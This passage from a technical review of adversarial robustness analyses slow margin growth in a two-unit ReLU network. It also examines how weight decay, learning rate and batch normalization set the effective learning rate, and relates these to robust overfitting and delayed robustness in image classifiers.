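f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training data are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearer training point, so the largest possible margin is 1, which occurs when the boundary is at zero.

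The proof assumes the exponential loss, a constant step size of at most 0.5, and a starting loss below 0.5, which implies that the network already classifies both points correctly. For almost all such starting weights, the gap between the margin and its best value shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

The reason is that each unit eventually responds to only one training point. Its weight and bias then change by equal amounts, so an imbalance between the units at the start never disappears. The decision boundary is at

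x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, and the denominator grows only with ln t. Starting from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero biases, with a step size of 0.05, their update rules give approximately these values:

| Steps | Decision boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.89 |
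| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The network starts with the best margin, loses about a fifth of it, and then recovers very slowly. It stays robust while it converges because its margin remains close to 80% of the best value or higher.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with He initialisation. The network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them. In all of these runs, the numerator settled near its predicted constant, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. The constant was at least 1 in about 10% of them. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best margin would require a denominator of about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

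They expect larger networks to be at least as slow, since a large network can contain a pair of units like this one, but they do not prove it. The delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues reported developed much faster, between 10,000 and 200,000 steps in their ResNet18. The margin in the two-unit example grows only from 0.83 to 0.88 over the same range. If the rise in robust accuracy is real, slow growth of the margin is unlikely to explain it.

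The proof also leaves out weight decay, which would remove the bottleneck in this example. The loss gradient does not change w₁ − b₁ or w₂ + b₂, the two quantities that keep the boundary away from zero. Weight decay on all four parameters multiplies both by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.0005, the boundary would be about 0.002 from zero after 200,000 steps, compared with 0.12 without weight decay. This fits the late robustness that Walker and colleagues found on artificial data but not their negative result on CIFAR-10, so the calculation may not carry over to deeper networks.

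## Why a setting can act one way early and another way late

The calculation for the two-unit network suggests that weight decay can change how fast training approaches a robust solution as well as which solution it finds. Something similar may happen in ordinary networks. Benz and colleagues found that, in standard training, high weight decay and a high initial learning rate raised LIGS early and lowered it by the end. With batch normalization, both settings help determine the effective size of each training step, and their influence on it changes over time.

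### Which settings change direction

In the standard-training columns below, "early" means the first epochs and "late" means the end of an ordinary run. In the adversarial-training columns, they mean before and after the first learning-rate drop. The table omits results reported only for the best checkpoint because they belong to neither stage. Blank cells mark effects that the studies did not measure.

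| Change | Standard, early | Standard, late | Adversarial, early | Adversarial, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Slightly higher LIGS | Slightly higher LIGS | | At a constant learning rate, robust accuracy falls and then recovers; in a small network it only rises |
| Deeper network | Slightly lower LIGS | Slightly lower LIGS; lower robust accuracy in VGG networks from 8 to 13 layers | | |
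| Other activation function than ReLU | Slightly higher LIGS with SELU | Slightly higher LIGS with SELU | | Less robust overfitting with SiLU |
| Higher weight decay | Higher LIGS, lower clean accuracy | Slightly lower LIGS, higher clean accuracy | Slower learning, later overfitting | Smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy |
| Higher initial learning rate | Higher LIGS, lower clean accuracy | Lower LIGS, higher clean accuracy | | Smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy |
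| Larger learning-rate drop | | | | Steeper fall in robust accuracy |
| Adam or AdamW instead of SGD | Slightly higher LIGS | Slightly higher LIGS, but lower robust accuracy in other tests | | Mixed results, probably with poor tuning |
| Muon instead of SGD | | | Higher robust accuracy in one network | Higher robust accuracy in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, lower in vision transformers |
| Batch normalization | Lower LIGS | Lower LIGS and robust accuracy | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

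High weight decay slows learning at first in both standard and adversarial training. By the end, it is associated with slightly lower LIGS in standard training but less overfitting in adversarial training.

### The effective learning rate

If batch normalization comes right after a layer, it cancels any change in the length of the layer's weights w, so the network's predictions depend only on the direction of w. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that weight decay therefore changes the size of the training steps but cannot make such a layer compute a simpler function.

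Lengthening w does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to w. Doubling w also halves the gradient, because a vector twice as long needs twice the change to turn by the same angle. Let G be the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. The gradient at w then has length G/‖w‖, and one step of SGD turns w by an angle of about

(η/‖w‖²)·G

The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². When η = 0.1, it is 0.1 for weights of length 1 and 0.025 for weights of length 2.

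Each step changes the length of w in two ways. The gradient step is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem it adds η²G²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖². Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Long weights shrink and short ones grow until the two amounts are equal, which happens at

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

Once ‖w‖ settles, the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² is √(2ηλ)/G. Before then, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its settled value shrinks by a fraction 4ηλ at each step, so about 63% of it is gone after 1/(4ηλ) steps.

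With momentum μ, η/(1 − μ) replaces η in these formulas. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum 0.9 acts like a rate of 1.0 (Defazio, 2025, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*). *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the weights approach this balance with or without momentum, provided G stays roughly constant for long enough. Van Laarhoven's table lists the settled rate as √(η/λ), but the paper's formulas give √(ηλ), as Wan and colleagues state.

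### A worked example

On CIFAR-10 with 391 steps per epoch, momentum of 0.9 makes a learning rate of 0.1 act like 1.0. With weight decay of 0.0005, 1/(4ηλ) is then 500 steps, or about 1.3 epochs. After a tenfold learning-rate drop, it is 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs. With the same drop but weight decay of 0.0001, it is 25,000 steps, or about 64 epochs.

The drop immediately cuts the effective learning rate tenfold because the weights have not yet changed. Weight decay then shrinks the weights towards a new, shorter length, and the effective rate rises towards √0.1, or about 0.32, times its value just before the drop. The table shows the effective rate as a share of that earlier value.

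| Epochs after the drop | Weight decay 0.0005 | Weight decay 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. They assume that normalization follows the layer, G is constant, each step is small and the weights had reached balance before the drop. The final layer usually has no normalization after it, so the argument does not apply there. G may also change, especially in standard training on CIFAR-10, where Defazio notes that gradients often shrink to almost nothing by the end.

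The schedule's length also matters. In Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch run, the second learning-rate drop comes 50 epochs after the first, so the effective rate has time to recover most of the way. In Pang and colleagues' default run, the second drop comes only five epochs after the first and training ends five epochs later, so the effective rate stays low until the end.

### How well the balance holds

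Experiments with standard training support the formulas. Van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to weight decay, as expected if only their product matters. Resetting the weights to length 1 after every step almost eliminated the effect of weight decay.

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, measured how long networks take to reach balance. They trained VGG16 networks until they settled, then cut the learning rate (η) tenfold and raised weight decay (λ) tenfold. This left the product ηλ unchanged but cut the effective rate to a tenth of its settled value. The number of steps it took to recover was roughly inversely proportional to ηλ.

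Wan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, dropping the learning rate at epochs 30, 60 and 80, and measured the angle by which its weights turned at each step. The angle settled at a new value within 15 epochs of the first drop, but training ended before it could settle after the later drops. When they divided the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each drop, the angle moved to its new value immediately.

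The balance takes much longer to develop with AdamW at a low learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) gives the time needed as about 1/(2ηλ) steps. At Pang and colleagues' AdamW settings, this is 10 million steps, or about 26,000 epochs, so their 110-epoch run ended long before the weights could settle. With Adam and an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, the problem is that different layers can learn at different speeds, because the settled rate depends on the size of the gradient.

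### What the effective learning rate explains

The effective learning rate can explain why high weight decay and a high learning rate had similar effects in Benz and colleagues' experiments. Raising either one fivefold multiplies the effective rate, once it settles, by √5, or about 2.2. Larger steps make the early fit noisier, which would lower clean accuracy and raise LIGS if LIGS falls as the network learns. The two settings should differ only at the start, because a higher learning rate enlarges the steps immediately, while higher weight decay enlarges them only after it has shrunk the weights.

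The higher final clean accuracy also fits this explanation. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 networks on Tiny-ImageNet with many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the error was lowest at a product of about 0.005. Below this value, raising either setting lowered the final test error.

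*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested the explanation by training a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 without weight decay but, after each epoch, rescaling every layer to the length it had in a run with weight decay. This changes the effective learning rate without changing the predictions. The rescaling closed almost the whole gap in clean accuracy, which was about 4 points in the main comparison. Adding weight decay to the final layer closed the rest.

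None of these experiments measured robustness. The effective learning rate alone does not predict it, because that rate describes how fast the weights change direction, whereas robustness depends on how the output responds to a changed image.

One possible connection is smoothness. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a larger constant learning rate lowers input curvature. They study how stable explanations of a prediction are under attack, not robust accuracy. Their result assumes that training is close to convergence and that the ratio of a layer's activations to their sensitivity does not fall as the learning rate rises. At first sight, this result conflicts with the lower LIGS that Benz and colleagues found at the end of training with a high initial learning rate.

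The learning-rate drop may explain the conflict. D'Angelo and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its weights. When they averaged the weights while the learning rate was still high, larger learning rates gave a smaller Jacobian. After they lowered the rate, the ordering reversed. This is the closest parallel to the LIGS reversal, but sensitivity to the weights is only indirectly related to sensitivity to the image.

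D'Angelo and colleagues also found that the early learning rate had a lasting effect that the settled state does not explain. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, then lowered every rate to 0.001 after 250 epochs. Networks with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and weight length but different test errors. Li and colleagues found that a low initial rate could match a high one after about 5,000 epochs. Both results make sense if the effects of early settings eventually fade but last longer than an ordinary training run.

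The explanation also depends on normalization. Humayun and colleagues found delayed robustness in networks without batch normalization, and Ma and colleagues compared optimisers in networks without it, so the explanation does not strictly apply to those networks. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay can still affect such networks by stopping the loss from falling to zero, which keeps the gradients noisy.

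### Robust features first

If networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, a setting that slows learning should raise LIGS early, because it delays the non-robust features. If the same setting eventually lets the network learn more non-robust features, LIGS should be lower at the end. This explanation matches both reversals in standard training, and it provides a link to robustness, which the effective learning rate does not.

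Benz and colleagues intervened on the data by using a dataset with conflicting features, and their results support this order of learning in networks with batch normalization. But they did not vary weight decay or learning rate, so the experiment does not show that either setting changes when the switch happens.

Another of their comparisons shows that LIGS depends on more than how much a network has learned. They replaced batch normalization in a ResNet with Fixup initialization, which sets the starting weights so that training stays stable without normalization. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but LIGS was higher. There is no such comparison at equal accuracy for weight decay and learning rate.

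This explanation does not cover delayed robustness, since it gives no reason for robustness to return after the network has learned non-robust features. It also does not easily explain why Gubri and colleagues' transfer attacks worked best just after a learning-rate drop, whether the targets were trained on robust or non-robust features. It predicts little about adversarial training, because the attack makes non-robust features unreliable from the start.

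### Memorisation after the learning-rate drop

In adversarial training, a setting that makes the network fit attacked images faster should help at first and hurt later, when the network starts to memorise them. In Pang and colleagues' runs, for example, low weight decay speeds up early learning but makes robust overfitting start earlier.

This explanation has the strongest experimental support because robust overfitting changed when researchers altered the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues moved or removed the learning-rate drop, and Dong and colleagues softened the labels.

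The climb in the effective learning rate after a learning-rate drop cannot be the main cause of robust overfitting. Larger steps should also make the training loss worse, but in robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training set keeps improving. In standard training, Li and colleagues do blame this climb for a slow rise in error after each drop, which resembles the decline that Rice and colleagues found in adversarial training. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies training without a fixed learning-rate schedule, also predicts that a rising effective rate will hurt performance.

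The effective learning rate helps explain why memorisation starts earlier with low weight decay. Cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowers the settled effective rate to 45% of its previous value, as would cutting the learning rate fivefold. A run with low weight decay therefore resembles one in which part of the learning-rate drop has already happened. This would explain why Pang and colleagues' runs with low weight decay began to overfit before the scheduled drop.

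The networks' lower effective learning rate could also explain why dropping the learning rate earlier did not close the gap in their experiment, since the earlier drop did not change the effective rate in the preceding epochs. Memorisation after the drop cannot account for the remaining gap. Combining weight decay of 0.0001 with a learning rate of 0.5, which gives the same product as the default settings, would test the effective-rate explanation directly. If the product is what matters, most of the gap should close.

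Pang and colleagues also plotted the model's predictions around test images, along an attack direction and a random direction. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 0.0005 than with lower values. Shrinking the weights in a normalized layer cannot by itself enlarge this region, so the direction of the weights must also have changed.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead emphasises the size of the weights. It reports that adversarially trained models have larger weights than standard ones, and suggests that networks need large weights to fit attacked images but then generalise poorly. In layers with normalization, however, larger weights may only reflect larger gradients, because under the balance formula doubling G makes the settled weights about 41% longer.

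Ghiasi and colleagues' adaptive weight decay comes close to an intervention on the effective rate in adversarial training. For a single normalized layer, the same balance implies that the effective rate under their method settles at 2c/G, where c is a constant the designer chooses. This value does not depend on the learning rate, so after a learning-rate drop the effective rate would climb back to its old value, rather than to 0.32 of it. Their gains in robust accuracy fit the idea that a higher effective rate limits memorisation, but their method also changes weight decay throughout training, so it does not isolate this effect. Applying Wan and colleagues' rescaling at the learning-rate drop in adversarial training would be a cleaner test.

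Memorisation does not explain the reversals in standard training. A setting that limits memorisation should leave the network more robust at the end, but networks trained with high weight decay or a high initial learning rate ended with lower LIGS.

The different training objectives may resolve this. Suppose a higher effective rate slows the early fit but leads to a better solution on the training objective. Standard training optimises clean accuracy, which the network can improve by using non-robust features, while adversarial training optimises accuracy on attacked images. The same increase in effective rate could then lower LIGS in standard training and raise robust accuracy in adversarial training. This is an inference from separate experiments, as no study in the table varies weight decay under both kinds of training.

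### Slow margin growth

A network can also become more robust after it has fitted its training data, because gradient descent keeps moving the decision boundary away from the images. In Smorodinsky and colleagues' two-unit network, the margin first shrank and then recovered. A short run would show only the shrinking margin, and it would take a very long run to see the recovery. Delayed robustness involves the same kind of reversal.

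However, that recovery is too slow to explain Humayun and colleagues' results, and a tenfold higher learning rate would advance it only about as much as training ten times as long. Slow margin growth also predicts no gain from weight decay in the first epochs, and it cannot explain robust overfitting, where robust accuracy falls on new images while rising on the training images.

If this explanation is right, weight decay should help late in standard training, because it would remove the bottleneck in the two-unit network. But high weight decay slightly lowered LIGS by the end of Benz and colleagues' runs, and weight decay did not make Walker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network robust. Walker and colleagues' Jacobian penalty did help, but it limits the output's slopes directly, so it does not test whether the margin would have grown without the penalty.
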